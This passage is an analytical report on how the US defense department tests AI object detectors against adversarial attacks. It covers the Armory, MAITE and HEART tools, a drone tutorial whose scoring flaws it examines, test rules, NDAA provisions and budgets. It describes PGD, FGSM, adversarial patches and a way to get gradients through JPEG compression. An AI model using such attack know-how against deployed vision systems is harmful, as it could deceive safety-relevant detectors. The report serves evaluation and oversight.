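In the library, a tester loads a dataset, wraps the model and chooses an attack, usually from ART. According to Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library*, which reproduces the developers' description, Armory scores the model on normal data, then under attack, and then with a defense in place. These results correspond to $N$, $P$ and $M$ in GARD's formulas, so an analyst could calculate DFOM from them.

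Installing the library is much simpler. But two laboratories are less likely to run exactly the same software, because the library's dependency file requires ART 1.15.1 but accepts any version of PyTorch from 2.0 onward. The MLflow log partly makes up for this by recording the attack's settings and the scores.

A GARD scenario came with a threat model, but a tester using armory-library has to decide what the enemy knows and can change. The move also dropped poisoning tests, which Two Six planned to add in a later release. A buyer who starts from someone else's trained model may need those tests more than a research team does.

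Two Six's sample notebook uses PGD to attack a classifier of food photographs. One version of the "Getting Started" tutorial for the Armory library still had question marks in place of the explanation of a dataset adapter. The code was public and easy to install, but a tester new to the subject would have needed better instructions.

### What MAITE requires

Even good libraries may not work together, because one may expect an image as a PyTorch tensor and another as a NumPy array, or they may describe detected objects differently. A tester then has to write code to connect each model to each tool, which could mean 60 pieces of code for 12 models and five test tools. With a common interface, each model and tool needs adapting only once, for a total of 17 adaptations.

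MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded research center, developed such an interface for JATIC. Its name, MAITE, stands for Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering, according to the laboratory's *MAITE (Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering)*. The laboratory's *MAITE's Vision for Interoperability in AI Test and Evaluation* says the developers wanted to ask little of people who build components and even less of people who combine them.

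MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Overview of MAITE Protocols* (2025) sets out the requirements. The main ones are:

| Component | What it must do |
|---|---|
| Model | Take a batch of inputs and return a prediction for each |
| Dataset | Report how many items it holds, and return any item by its number |
| Metric | Add a batch of predictions and correct answers to its records, compute a score from them, and clear the records |
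| Augmentation | Take a batch of data and return a changed version |

Each component must also have an identifier, such as a name. A dataset item consists of a picture, the correct answer, and a record that contains at least an identifier for the picture. The record can hold other facts about the picture, such as the hour it was taken.

Pictures are arrays ordered by color channel, height and width. In a classification task with four labels, the correct answer for the third label is [0, 0, 1, 0], and a model might return [0.1, 0.0, 0.7, 0.2]. For object detection, the model's answer for each picture gives the corners, label and confidence score of every box.

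MAITE has a function called `evaluate` that combines these components:

1. The dataset supplies a batch of pictures and correct answers.
2. If the tester has chosen an augmentation, it changes the batch.
3. The model makes its predictions.
4. The metric records the predictions and the correct answers.
5. After the last batch, the metric computes the score.

In the laboratory's example of a metric, a classifier gets one of two pictures right in the first batch, and the score is 0.5. It gets both right in the second batch, and the score rises to 0.75 because three of the four answers so far are correct.

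An adversarial attack can replace the augmentation in step 2, since both take in pictures and return altered ones. To run an attack instead of simulated haze, the tester changes only one argument of `evaluate`. An ordinary test can then include deliberate attacks without a separate testbed.

GARD's Armory required each attack and defense to be a subclass of an ART class, which tied everything to ART. MAITE only requires a component to have functions with the right names and types. A programmer can write a compatible model without importing MAITE, and a type checker, which examines code before it runs, can find most mismatches.

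The checker can't catch errors in the shapes of arrays, because MAITE describes the shapes in its documentation but not in the types that the checker compares. It also can't catch differences in the scale of color values, because MAITE's image interface doesn't fix that scale. The same attack limit can therefore allow very different changes in two datasets that both satisfy the interface. GARD's Armory avoided this problem by preparing every dataset the same way.

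MAITE also does not require a model to supply gradients, so a JATIC tool that runs PGD or another white-box attack has to get them through its own wrapper.

### HEART, a smaller ART for defense testers

IBM built the Hardened Extension of ART (HEART). According to a conference page, *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*, IBM developed it with JATIC and focused on defense uses such as drones and surveillance. CDAO's list in February 2024 included only ART, not HEART.

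IBM's *Introduction to HEART* describes HEART as a selected subset of ART. IBM organized the selection around three questions about an attack: whether someone could carry it out in the physical world, what kind of change it makes to the image, and whether it is white-box or black-box. HEART's drone tutorial runs three methods from ART: the PGD attack, a second attack that places an adversarial patch in the image, and JPEG compression as a defense. It also loads the code for FGSM and adversarial training but doesn't run it. IBM's *How to Simulate White Box Attacks* demonstrates PGD and patches on drone imagery with a model that the tester supplies.

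HEART uses ART to compute attacks. It adds a wrapper that lets an ART attack work as a MAITE augmentation and another that lets a detector work with both ART and MAITE. It also has its own versions of common metrics. Each attack returns the altered images and a record, which for a patch attack includes the patch and a mask showing its shape. IBM also provides guides and a simple app for people who don't want to write much code.

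Choosing from a short list makes a tester less likely to pick an irrelevant method. But an enemy is not restricted to that list, and someone testing an unusual defense may need to go back to ART or write a new attack. IBM's *Overview* of patches advises testers to establish the exact threat model, including what the attacker may know about the model, before making a patch.

### The drone tutorial

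IBM's *DoD Tutorial* teaches HEART through Amelia, a fictional Pentagon test engineer working to improve object detection by drones. She loads a detector, attacks it and defends it. The scores below are mean average precision, which is the average precision for each kind of object, averaged over all kinds, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Reported score |
|---|---|
| Untouched pictures | 1 |
| PGD attack, no defense | 0.08463 |
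| PGD attack, JPEG compression | 0.27401 |
| Patch attack | None |

Amelia takes five street scenes from VisDrone, a public collection of drone images, and resizes them to 800 × 800 pixels. Her detector is a standard public model built on the ResNet-50 network. It detects everyday objects such as cars, trucks, giraffes and toasters, but has no label for a tank.

Amelia's code discards the human-checked boxes that come with VisDrone and uses the detector's own predictions, where it was more than 90% confident, as the correct answers. The detector is therefore bound to score 1 on untouched pictures, even if it missed half the cars. The object types listed with the score include skis and a snowboard, though these may be low-confidence guesses.

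Amelia considers how an enemy might interfere with the pictures and chooses PGD. She lets each color value change by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, sets the step size to 0.01 and runs one step. She then passes the attack to `evaluate` as an augmentation.

The score falls to 0.08463. In the pictures, the detector reports people where there are none, misses many vehicles, and labels trucks and signs as snowboards. A single step without a random start can use only a third of the permitted change, so this is an FGSM attack with a limit of 0.01. Even with this attack, small changes to the pictures badly disrupt the detector, and a stronger attack might lower the score further.

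The exact figure means less because mean average precision gives every kind of object equal weight, and some kinds probably occur only once or twice in five pictures, so missing the only bus could lower the score as much as missing every car.

**Defending it.** Next, Amelia adds JPEG compression at a quality setting of 25 out of 100. The false people disappear, and some of the missing cars and trucks return. IBM reports a score of 0.27401 with the defense, compared with 0.08463 without it. If the two figures are comparable, GARD's formula gives

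$$\text{DFOM} = \frac{0.27401-0.08463}{1-0.08463} = 0.21$$

which would miss even the Phase 1 goal of 0.3.

The figures may not be comparable because of how the code stores the detector's predictions. After the attack, Amelia runs the detector on the altered pictures and saves the results as `detections`, overwriting the predictions for the untouched pictures. She then treats `detections` as the correct answers when she scores the defense. If IBM ran the code in the order shown, the score measures how closely the defended detector's predictions match the wrong ones caused by the attack. A perfect defense would then score badly, because it would restore the original predictions. IBM may have calculated its figure in a different order, but a tester who copies the code for another model will repeat the mistake.

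The attack also isn't designed to beat the compression, because Amelia's code calculates it on the undefended detector and then scores it on the defended one. IBM acknowledges that she should attack the whole model, but says this isn't currently possible because gradients can't pass back through the compression. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* had already explained a way around this in 2018. An attacker can compress the picture when running the model, then calculate the gradient as if the compression had changed nothing.

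Amelia then reasons that JPEG compression will remove slight noise more easily than a strong local pattern, and places a round patch near the top left corner of one picture. The patch is at most 50 pixels across and covers about 0.3% of the picture, a much smaller share than a typical APRICOT patch did. ART adjusts the pattern over 50 steps to make the detector mislabel the objects it finds. Amelia's code sets the target label to the number of sample pictures, 5, which is the label for "airplane".

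IBM's code never runs the defended detector on the patched picture. It takes the boxes that the undefended detector found before the patch was added and draws them on the patched picture. The code therefore does not support IBM's conclusion that the patch works, which IBM bases on several boxes disappearing from the picture. IBM also gives no score. IBM calls the patch attack adaptive because Amelia chose it with the compression in mind, but ART designs the patch against the detector without compression.

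IBM warns that Amelia's settings are only a starting point and that she should adjust them to learn more about the threat. It also calls JPEG compression a "mitigating defense", which may reduce an attack's effect but has no mathematical guarantee.

### What Amelia could decide

At the end, Amelia has her scores, some pictures with boxes, a sample patch and code she can rerun. These are enough for her to ask the developer for a more robust model or her managers for a proper adversarial test. She could also easily swap in another detector, since MAITE would let her keep the same pictures, attack and metric.

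She shouldn't use the scores to choose between detectors, though, as long as each detector's normal detections are treated as the correct answers. Suppose the pictures contain 50 vehicles. Detector A finds 40 of them normally and 20 under attack, so it scores 50%. Detector B finds 10 normally and 8 under attack, so it scores 80%. B looks more robust, but A finds more than twice as many vehicles under attack. Using boxes drawn by people as the correct answers would fix this.

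Accepting the drone would require more evidence. Amelia would have to use far more than five pictures, taken with the drone's own camera and showing the vehicles it is supposed to find. Estimating a simple detection rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 385 independent examples. She would also need to strengthen the attack until the score stopped falling and tailor it to any defense on the drone.

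HEART can do much of that work if Amelia supplies better data and settings. She would still need a minimum score to decide whether the detector passes. HEART and MAITE do not set one, so the program would have to put it in the contract or the test plan.

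## What the test rules ask of a program

The Pentagon's test rules govern what goes into a program's contract and test plan, but none of the main rules requires the program to use HEART, ART or Armory. One binding manual requires testers to include deliberate attacks on AI, but only in live-fire testing, which a small drone may never go through. For developmental testing, the stage that suits HEART best, programs have an advisory guidebook and a 2026 cyber manual that requires them to consider attacks on AI but not to run any.

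### Which texts bind a program manager

Department instructions and manuals set out what a program has to do, and guidebooks explain how to do it, according to webinar slides on testing AI from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information center. In a manual, "must" and "will" create a duty, while "may" and "should" leave the choice to the reader. In a guidebook, even "must" is only advice. The developmental test office wrote in its AI guidebook that test planning "must account for" adversarial vulnerability, but a program manager can ignore that sentence without breaking a rule.

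### Operational testing: one firm duty and several soft ones

The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, set its rules for AI in *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on December 9, 2024. The rules apply to AI-enabled and autonomous systems on every acquisition route, regardless of price. They focus on supervised learning, in which a model, such as a drone's object detector, learns from labeled examples. The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until DOT&E considers its test procedures for them mature.

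Four passages deal with deliberate attack, and their wording differs in force.

| Passage | Verb | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Live-fire testing | "must" include | Counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion and extraction |
| Operational and live-fire test plans | "must" account for | Conditions that could push the system outside its expected limits, with malicious poisoning as one example |
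| Testing in general | "will" involve | Scientific methods for measuring a model's performance, with robustness against adversarial inputs as one example |
| Testing the AI model | "may" include | Tracking the model's performance, including under adversarial attack |

The first row has the strongest language on the subject in any of these rules. DOT&E defines evasion as a deliberate attempt to deceive an AI system or make it produce inaccurate results, which covers both PGD and a printed patch. Live-fire testing traditionally meant shooting at a vehicle or aircraft to see how well it survived. DOT&E now includes cyberattacks and some electronic attacks in it, and the Department of Defense's companion rules, *DoD Manual 5000.99* (2024), are titled "Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing".

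The requirement has two weaknesses. Federal law requires this kind of testing for "covered systems," and an inexpensive drone with no crew may not be one. If it isn't, the sentence about evasion probably doesn't apply to it. The manual also sets no threat model, attack strength or passing score, so a single FGSM step on five pictures, as in IBM's tutorial, would arguably count as evasion testing.

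In ART, extraction means copying a model, but DOT&E defines it as using AI techniques to retrieve information or features from data, which describes ordinary data analysis. A tester who followed DOT&E's definition literally would not run an attack.

The third row is debatable. DOT&E lists accuracy, precision, recall and robustness against adversarial inputs as examples of what testers might measure. (Precision is the share of reported objects that are really there, and recall is the share of real objects that the model reports.) A strict reader could take all four as expected, but a program that measured only the first three would not clearly have broken the rule. When DOT&E tells programs which model metrics to put in their test strategy, it names the first three but not robustness.

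Other parts of the manual would help somebody who wanted to run a serious attack:

- The program manager must give testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications.
- Testers are to advise on contract terms, including access to the model's architecture and trained parameters, which a white-box attack needs.
- Testers must hold back test data that the developer has never seen.
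- The program's test planning team must include experts in AI.
- Testers must automate as much as possible, including security tests, which suits a library like HEART.

The manual's procedures don't mention JATIC, HEART, ART or Armory. The closest provision assigns CDAO to work with the two main test offices on common tools for testing AI.

The rules still appear to be in force. A June 2026 copy of the DAU log, which is incomplete, shows no replacement for the general operational test instruction that the AI manual implements. The Department of Defense also cites the test instruction as governing in a newer instruction issued under the Department of War name. The rules' wording may still change in the policy revision the department planned for 2026.

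### Developmental testing: good advice without a rule

Developmental testers have no equivalent manual for AI. In May 2026, the Department of Defense's web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* still carried a notice that formally approved policy was "not yet available". It referred readers to the guidebook in the meantime.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) makes a technical case for adversarial testing. Testers of physical systems usually measure performance at selected points and estimate what happens between them. This works for an aircraft because its behavior mostly changes smoothly, and engineers know to expect trouble near the speed of sound. No theory predicts where a machine-learning model will fail. It can fail between two test points where it performed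 well, so the usual method makes the model seem more predictable than it is.

The guidebook separates average from worst-case performance and recommends different tests for each. For the worst case it suggests red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, and "search-based adversarial testing", in which each result determines the next input, as in PGD.

Some of the guidebook's advice on attacks comes from CDAO's test frameworks, which it summarizes. The frameworks are also recommendations, and they follow the office's four kinds of testing.

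| Work under way | Advice on deliberate attack |
|---|---|
| Preparing data | Assess whether anyone has poisoned the data |
| Testing the model | Consider adversarial testing, one of several suggested methods |
| Integrating the model into a system | Write a threat model, build test cases and search automatically for new weaknesses |
| Testing in mission conditions | Create adversarial examples, and measure which features make the system more or less vulnerable |

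CDAO's recommendation of a threat model is the most useful of these. The guidebook agrees that such models could be valuable but cautions that the expertise and cost of developing them are "usually considerable". A small program could take that as a reason to skip the step.

The advice on adversarial examples is less careful. It tells testers to create them "and use other robustness training techniques", which mixes testing with training. Adversarial training is normally the developer's job. If testers give the developer their attacked pictures to train on, a good score on those pictures no longer shows how the model would handle a new attack. The operational manual's rule on withheld data is meant to prevent the same problem with ordinary pictures.

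The guidebook also has a checklist for test teams, who need not answer every question. The questions include whether anyone has evaluated the data for poisoning and whether "brittleness and robustness" have been "adequately characterized". None is directly about whether a tester has attacked the model, although one is about whether the cybersecurity plans cover adversarial actions.

According to the guidebook, some specialists use "robustness" to mean that a system is insensitive to small changes in its input, while others use it to mean that the system's worst-case performance is still acceptable. A team that adopted the first meaning could test a detector with random noise alone and report that it is robust.

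The passages on adversarial testing name none of GARD's tools. JATIC appears as the name of a CDAO documentation site where readers can find the frameworks. According to the guidebook, several tools can automate adversarial testing, but all of them assume the program has an accredited simulation. That condition suits tests of whole systems better than HEART, which needs only a model and stored images.

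According to the guidebook, one binding rule, the department's 2024 instruction on modeling and simulation, covers trained AI models and their data. On that reading, a program must verify and validate both and get them accredited for a specific use, and must check the data for poisoning. But the guidebook also says that the department had issued no official guidance on how to comply for data. It leaves AI-specific cyber risks to a later edition of the department's cyber test guidebook.

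### The cyber manual and the decision to accept

The rule closest to the acceptance decision is a cybersecurity one, the Department of War's *DoW Manual 5000.103* (2026). It took effect on February 25, 2026, and covers every system, including prototypes that don't yet belong to an acquisition program. Each program forms a cyber working group, which maps the system's attack surface, meaning all the places where an attacker could get at it. The group must draw on a table of examples, which includes a row for AI with three things to consider: poisoning of training data and model parameters, "altered analytics and other attacks", and model extraction.

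Evasion is not named, though "other attacks" could include it. The group's findings then go into a risk assessment, which sets priorities for testing. If the group decides that deceptive inputs threaten the mission, the testers have grounds to run an attack, and they are not allowed to leave out a component because they expect it to fail. If the group ranks the risk low, nobody has to test for it.

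A cyber team could reasonably regard a printed patch as outside cybersecurity, because the patch never touches a network and the attacker doesn't need access to the drone. DOT&E dealt with this in its own manual by telling live-fire testers to consider attacks through a system's sensors, but the AI row in the cyber table doesn't mention sensors.

If the cyber team does test the detector, its result has a direct route to acceptance:

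1. The government tests the delivered product, which may be a single software release, before government developmental testing begins.
2. The testers recommend that the program manager either accept a product with vulnerabilities that put the mission at risk or return it to the contractor for repair.
3. The program manager decides what to do.

The working group also helps write contract terms on what the contractor must repair if the government rejects the system. The manual sets no minimum score for acceptance, so a bad test result can stop acceptance only if the program manager decides it should.

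### What Congress ordered

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 became law on December 18, 2025. Three of its sections concern attacks or model testing, and all three depend on documents that the department has to write first.

**Section 1512** orders a department-wide cybersecurity policy for AI within 180 days, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. That put the deadline at June 16, 2026. The policy concerns the department itself, whereas Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI* and other commentary on the act concentrate on contractors. According to Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025), the policy must deal with threats such as model tampering, data leakage, prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a language model reads) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). It must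 also include standards for testing the integrity and resilience of AI systems. Most of the listed threats apply more to chatbots than to vision systems, although attackers can tamper with vision models too.

A report to Congress on the Pentagon's AI security was due on August 31, 2026. The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* (2026), a commentary from earlier that month, described the report as still owed. It is unclear whether the department met this deadline.

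**Section 1513** covers what the department buys. It orders a security framework for AI that weighs the cost of each requirement against its benefit, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). The department must then write the framework into its procurement regulations and its cybersecurity certification program for contractors, according to Crowell & Moring. Until it does, the framework adds no duty for a company that sells a detector. On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended the second phase of the certification program, according to the Washington Examiner, which makes early enforcement through that program less likely.

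**Section 1533** is closest to a general duty to test models. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) reproduces the text, which sets these deadlines:

| Deadline | Duty |
|---|---|
| June 1, 2026 | Set up a cross-functional team under the head of CDAO |
| June 1, 2027 | Finish a standard framework for assessing AI models |
| January 1, 2028 | Assess every major AI system with it |

The framework must contain testing procedures, performance standards and security requirements. Congress did not mention adversarial attacks, so the team will decide whether to include them. Congress also set no consequence for a poor assessment. According to an analysis in Lawfare, the framework is unlikely to be as safety-oriented as the text suggests, but Congress and the Pentagon agree more on AI and cybersecurity.

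A House Armed Services Committee panel's draft for fiscal 2027 proposed both a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly, but it is only a draft and imposes no requirements.

### A drone's detector, from contract to fielding

Suppose the Army buys 400 small scouting drones with a contractor-trained detector that marks vehicles on the operator's screen. The program is too small for the joint oversight list. A HEART result could be used at five points in the program.

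| Decision | Use of a HEART result | Who would read it | Could a bad result stop the program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing the contract | Helps set a minimum score under a stated attack | Program manager, contracting officer | Not yet, but it creates grounds for refusal later |
| Approving the test strategy | Becomes planned evidence for a later decision | Test working group, approving official | No |
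| Accepting a delivery | Supports a recommendation to return the product | Cyber testers, program manager | Yes, if the program manager agrees |
| Ending developmental testing | Shows a weakness to repair or retest | Chief developmental tester, program manager | Only if they choose to wait |
| Fielding the drone | Helps testers choose patches to print for the range | Operational testers, acquisition official | Yes, if the official gives it enough weight |

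The contract matters most. For example, a test set might have 1,000 pictures with one vehicle in each, and the detector might find 850 vehicles in the untouched pictures but 300 when HEART adds a patch. If the contract requires only 800 on untouched pictures, the contractor has delivered what it promised. If the contract also requires 600 under a patch of a stated size, made with full knowledge of the model and its defenses, the Army can refuse delivery. The program manager can put that second requirement in the contract without any change to department-wide rules.

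The contract also determines whether HEART can run a white-box attack, because the Army must first obtain the model's parameters. According to the guidebook, the government sometimes cannot even query a model on its own. In that case, Army testers would have to use transfer attacks instead.

The next planning document is the test strategy, which the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.100* (2024) governs. It includes a table that matches each coming decision with the evidence it needs. Listing a HEART run in that table ties its results to a decision-maker and a date. Otherwise, the results may go no further than an engineer's report. The guidebook also advises programs to plan how they will validate their test tools, which could help the Army catch problems like the scoring order in IBM's tutorial.

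Neither the research and engineering office nor DOT&E has this program on its list, so the Army would choose the official who approves the developmental cyber plan. No one outside the Army would have to notice that the plan contains no attack.

An Army team that first uses HEART during government developmental testing could discover that an attack works on a detector it has already accepted, because cyber acceptance testing comes earlier. The team can still report the flaw and ask for a repair, but it would have more leverage if it ran the attack on delivery or waited for the next software release, which brings a new acceptance decision. The cyber results also go to the official who decides whether the system may operate on department networks.

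None of the three new statutory duties would change much for this drone. With one operator for each of the 400 drones, the detector would fall short of the 500 users a year required for a "major" AI system under Section 1533. With two operators per drone it would have enough users, but it would also have to affect an information system whose compromise could do serious harm.

The drone would face a stricter review if it chose and attacked targets on its own. According to the guidebook, the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons requires a senior panel to verify, before formal development begins, that the test plans will establish the weapon's reliability in realistic conditions, "including possible adversarial action". A second review before fielding checks whether the testing was adequate. The department's companion guidebook on autonomous systems (Department of Defense,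 2025) covers the same directive. A HEART score could be part of the evidence for either review, but the panel would also need to know how the whole weapon behaves when somebody tries to deceive it.

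## Who has used the tools, and who maintains them now

No rule requires the Army to run HEART on a new drone's detector, so its testers have to choose to. The best evidence that someone has done so would be a test report from a named program, describing the attack it ran and its model's score. A contract requiring an attack with ART, HEART or Armory would be nearly as good, because the contractor would have to deliver a result. User counts, conference talks and company announcements are weaker evidence, since people can download a tool or attend a talk without testing anything the Pentagon plans to buy. CDAO, IBM and the companies working on JATIC have mostly published this weaker kind.

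### Talks, announcements and a missing number

In July 2026 CDAO's *Analytic Tools* web page still listed JATIC among the office's products. It described JATIC as software for defense programs, research labs, companies and universities, but gave no number of users. The same page listed more than 17,000 users for GAMECHANGER, a tool that searches defense policy documents. GAMECHANGER requires a department access card, so restricted access didn't stop CDAO from publishing that count. CDAO may not know how many people use JATIC's libraries, because anyone can install the public ones without signing in. The number may also be too small to advertise.

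In February 2024, a year into JATIC's development, CDAO was still looking for users, which is normal at that stage. It asked government teams to contribute research tools that JATIC could adopt, describe their testing needs and comment on the software.

The same slides list lessons that CDAO's staff learned from helping several AI programs with testing. They advised programs to keep some data in reserve, because the first split between training and test data would almost certainly be wrong, and to expect to replace their first metrics. They also advised using test results to decide which data to collect next. None of the lessons was about deliberate attack, though the teams may have had more basic problems to solve first.

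A 2025 talk at *DATAWorks*, a conference on defense and aerospace testing, presented ART and HEART and pointed the audience to the public code. The talk's web page doesn't name a program that had used either tool.

Contractors make larger claims. MetroStar's *Integrating AI into Government Agencies* credits JATIC with significantly improving the safety, efficiency and effectiveness of military operations, but MetroStar worked on JATIC and is describing its own project. Measuring such an effect would require comparing programs that used JATIC with similar programs that did not.

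The Army also buys AI testing from companies. According to Intelligence Community News, Striveworks announced in January 2026 that the Army had chosen it to provide AI test services under a small-business research award. Such a company can use its own software, so the Army could test a model against deliberate attacks without using ART or HEART. The Army could also buy testing that includes no attacks.

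Academic use is easier to show. Liu and colleagues, for example, ran some tests of their patch defense on a model supplied with Armory. But GARD was built around such researchers, and their papers don't show that a military tester has done the same.

Stronger evidence, if it exists, is most likely to come from the services' own AI programs. Project Maven began in 2017 as an effort to find objects in drone video, similar to the task in IBM's tutorial. The department folded Maven programs into CDAO when it created the office, according to MeriTalk. Project Linchpin is the Army's program for building, testing and delivering machine-learning models to its other programs. A clause requiring HEART in either program's contracts would be better evidence than all the talks and announcements. CDAO doesn't name either program as a JATIC user in its slides or on its web page, but it doesn't name any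 other users there either.

### What downloads and bug reports show

Ecosyste.ms lists 61 downloads in one month for Two Six Technologies' armory-library from PyPI, the public index that Python programmers install packages from. That figure is a poor measure of how many people use the library. A team that reinstalls it for an automatic test every working day makes about 21 downloads a month, so three such teams would account for roughly the total. A laboratory that downloads the library once and copies it to 50 computers on a closed network adds only one. PyPI also doesn't count copies that testers take from JATIC's own server.

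Bug reports are more informative, because people who rely on software tend to report its problems. Five accounts had opened all 117 reports and requests on armory-library's public GitHub page, and four of those accounts belong to people who also wrote its code. Either very few outsiders were using the library, or they were reporting problems elsewhere. Defense testers, for example, could have been using JATIC's closed server.

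GARD's version of Armory attracted far more public interest than JATIC's. By August 2025 it had 183 stars, which work like bookmarks on GitHub, and 66 forks, which are copies that other people can modify. The JATIC version had 18 stars and 5 forks. GARD's version had more time to collect them because it had been public since 2019, but the gap means that someone searching for Armory is likely to find the retired GARD version first.

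### Who keeps the code running

| Software | Owner | Latest known release | Last known code change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GARD's Armory | Two Six Technologies | 0.19.2, November 14, 2023 | January 19, 2024 |
| armory-library | Two Six Technologies | Its twelfth | Probably between mid-2024 and late 2025 |
| HEART | IBM | 0.4.4, current in May 2026 | September 2024 or later |

Two Six published 46 versions of GARD's Armory package between February 2020 and November 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed* page. In March 2024, ten weeks after the package's last code change, Matt Turek said DARPA had provided GARD tools to CDAO. By then, only the JATIC version was still in development.

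Two Six says in the newer library's documentation that it archived the GARD repository in 2024 and will not develop it further. GitHub makes archived repositories read-only and displays a notice on them, but in August 2025 it still marked this one as active. An automated check at that time found no changes or discussion in the previous 90 days, and 73 issues remained open.

Two Six wrote this version of Armory for Python 3.8, 3.9 and 3.10, and Python's developers planned to end security fixes for 3.10 in October 2026. After that, a test organization that has to get software approved for a defense network would struggle to justify using this version. The automated check also found that only 1 of 29 installation commands in the build files specified an exact file, so someone who rebuilds the container today may get different software from what GARD's evaluators used. Saved copies of the original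 containers don't have this problem.

**armory-library** was still being updated when Ecosyste.ms last checked it, though work had slowed. Three people had made 73 changes over the previous year, the most recent about two months before the check. The code's history contains 2,985 changes, including those that Two Six copied from GARD's version, which ended with 2,030. Two Six therefore probably made at least 950 changes for JATIC, most of them before that last year. These counts measure effort only roughly, since one change can be a corrected typo or a new attack, but they are consistent with a team that has finished building and moved on to maintenance.

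Armory-library still requires ART 1.15.1, so it runs on older attack code than GARD's Armory, which had reached ART 1.16. Its users won't get ART's later fixes and new attacks until Two Six changes that requirement. A Python environment can hold only one version of ART, so a tester who wants HEART and armory-library in the same environment needs a HEART release that accepts 1.15.1.

The package page for IBM's *Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (HEART)* gives no release date for version 0.4.4, but IBM uploaded it with Python 3.11.10, so it came out no earlier than that Python version, which was released in September 2024. The installable file is only about 33 kilobytes because the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) does nearly all the computing. IBM therefore has little code to maintain, but a change in how ART names or arranges its functions could break HEART.

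Both JATIC tools therefore depend on ART, which belongs to the LF AI & Data Foundation, not the Pentagon. Researchers outside defense find faults in ART and add attacks at no cost to the department, but the foundation has no duty to keep ART working for military testers. If its changes no longer suited them, CDAO would have to pay somebody to maintain a copy, which the MIT license allows.

### What the operational test office reported

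DOT&E's annual reports are the best regular public account of how well the department can test new technology. According to Bertuca (2025), in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*, DOT&E's fiscal 2024 report described testers who lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate major weapons against emerging technologies such as AI. DOT&E expected several new test manuals to help but also asked for more resources.

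A year later, DOT&E was still asking for significant and sustained investment in test facilities that can imitate threats based on AI, software and other new technology. Acting director Carroll Quade made the request in the introduction to the office's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). He also wanted closer work with universities and national laboratories, because the test workforce needs deep expertise in many fields.

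In *Test and Evaluation Resources*, its chapter on ranges, equipment and staff, DOT&E says it wants more people who understand software integration and data analysis, to measure how well AI-enabled systems perform and how risky they are. It also wants cyber test teams to learn "AI and machine learning-based approaches to cyberspace attack and defense". The phrase more naturally means using AI to break into networks or protect them, though it could include attacks on AI models. DOT&E also planned to study the department's whole test workforce to find out which skills it had lost in the recent staff cuts.

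Much of the chapter lists enemy equipment that testers need to imitate, including fighter aircraft with advanced radars, hypersonic missiles, radar jammers and a diesel-electric submarine. DOT&E did not ask for anything designed to deceive a vision model. The closest item is a supply of movable shells shaped like enemy vehicles, with the coatings, camouflage and decoys an enemy would use. A tester could put printed patches on a shell and see whether a drone's detector still recognized it.

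Neither the introduction nor the resources chapter describes an adversarial test of a model. Such a test would more likely appear in the entry for the program that ran it. Most of those entries cover a whole weapon in two or three pages, so a test of a single vision model could easily be left out.

Quade also wanted operational testers to use data from contractors and developmental testing, and to reduce or even eliminate the divisions between the three kinds of testing. This could make a tool like HEART more useful, because a result from early in development would count toward the final evaluation. Early testing would also matter more, because if the contractor had never attacked the detector, the operational testers would inherit data with no attacks in it.

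### Money for oversight

The Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026) includes a sharp cut for DOT&E. The amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Part of DOT&E's budget | 2025, actual | 2026, total | 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational testing | 136.2 | 151.5 | 101.4 |
| Live-fire testing | 109.6 | 108.1 | 11.0 |
| Test activities and analyses | 102.9 | 76.5 | None |
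| Total | 348.7 | 336.1 | 112.4 |

The request would reduce the total by two-thirds in one year. It would cut funding by 90% for live-fire testing, the only testing in which DOT&E firmly requires evasion attacks. The department gave no reason in the exhibit, and some of the money may have moved to another account. Weapon programs also pay for much of their own live-fire testing, so the amount of testing would not necessarily fall by 90%. But DOT&E would have much less money to check whether a program had done what the manual requires.

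### JATIC's contracts and budget lines

CDAO continued to pay for JATIC after the prototype stage. In November 2024, Kitware (2024) announced a $2.2 million second-phase contract for its tools that explain a model's answers and simulate natural changes in images. These tools don't run deliberate attacks, so a program could use JATIC and report that it had tested a model's robustness without ever attacking the model. The attack tools had separate funding, since Two Six credits its own Army contract for JATIC.

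JATIC's total budget is harder to find because HigherGov's summaries of three likely CDAO budget lines don't name the program. *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO)* includes frameworks for AI testing in a very large account that also paid for data platforms and digital services. *Alpha-1 Development Activities* lists test tools among shared services for building AI. *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities* covers tools for responsible AI and assurance, meaning evidence that a system works as intended. The amounts are again in millions of dollars.

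| Budget line | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main CDAO development line | 274.9 | 615.2 | 371.8 requested | 380.9 forecast in March 2024 |
| Alpha-1 | 0 | 52.9 | 53.3 | 582.6 requested |
| Responsible AI and assurance | 12.4 | 13.0 | 9.3 | 0 requested |

A contract the size of Kitware's would be 0.4% of the largest amount in the table, so JATIC could double or disappear with no visible change in the larger lines. The jump in Alpha-1 also doesn't show that the department was spending more on testing, because the 2026 request included access to commercial generative AI, cloud computing for military commands and a large reorganization of existing work, according to HigherGov.

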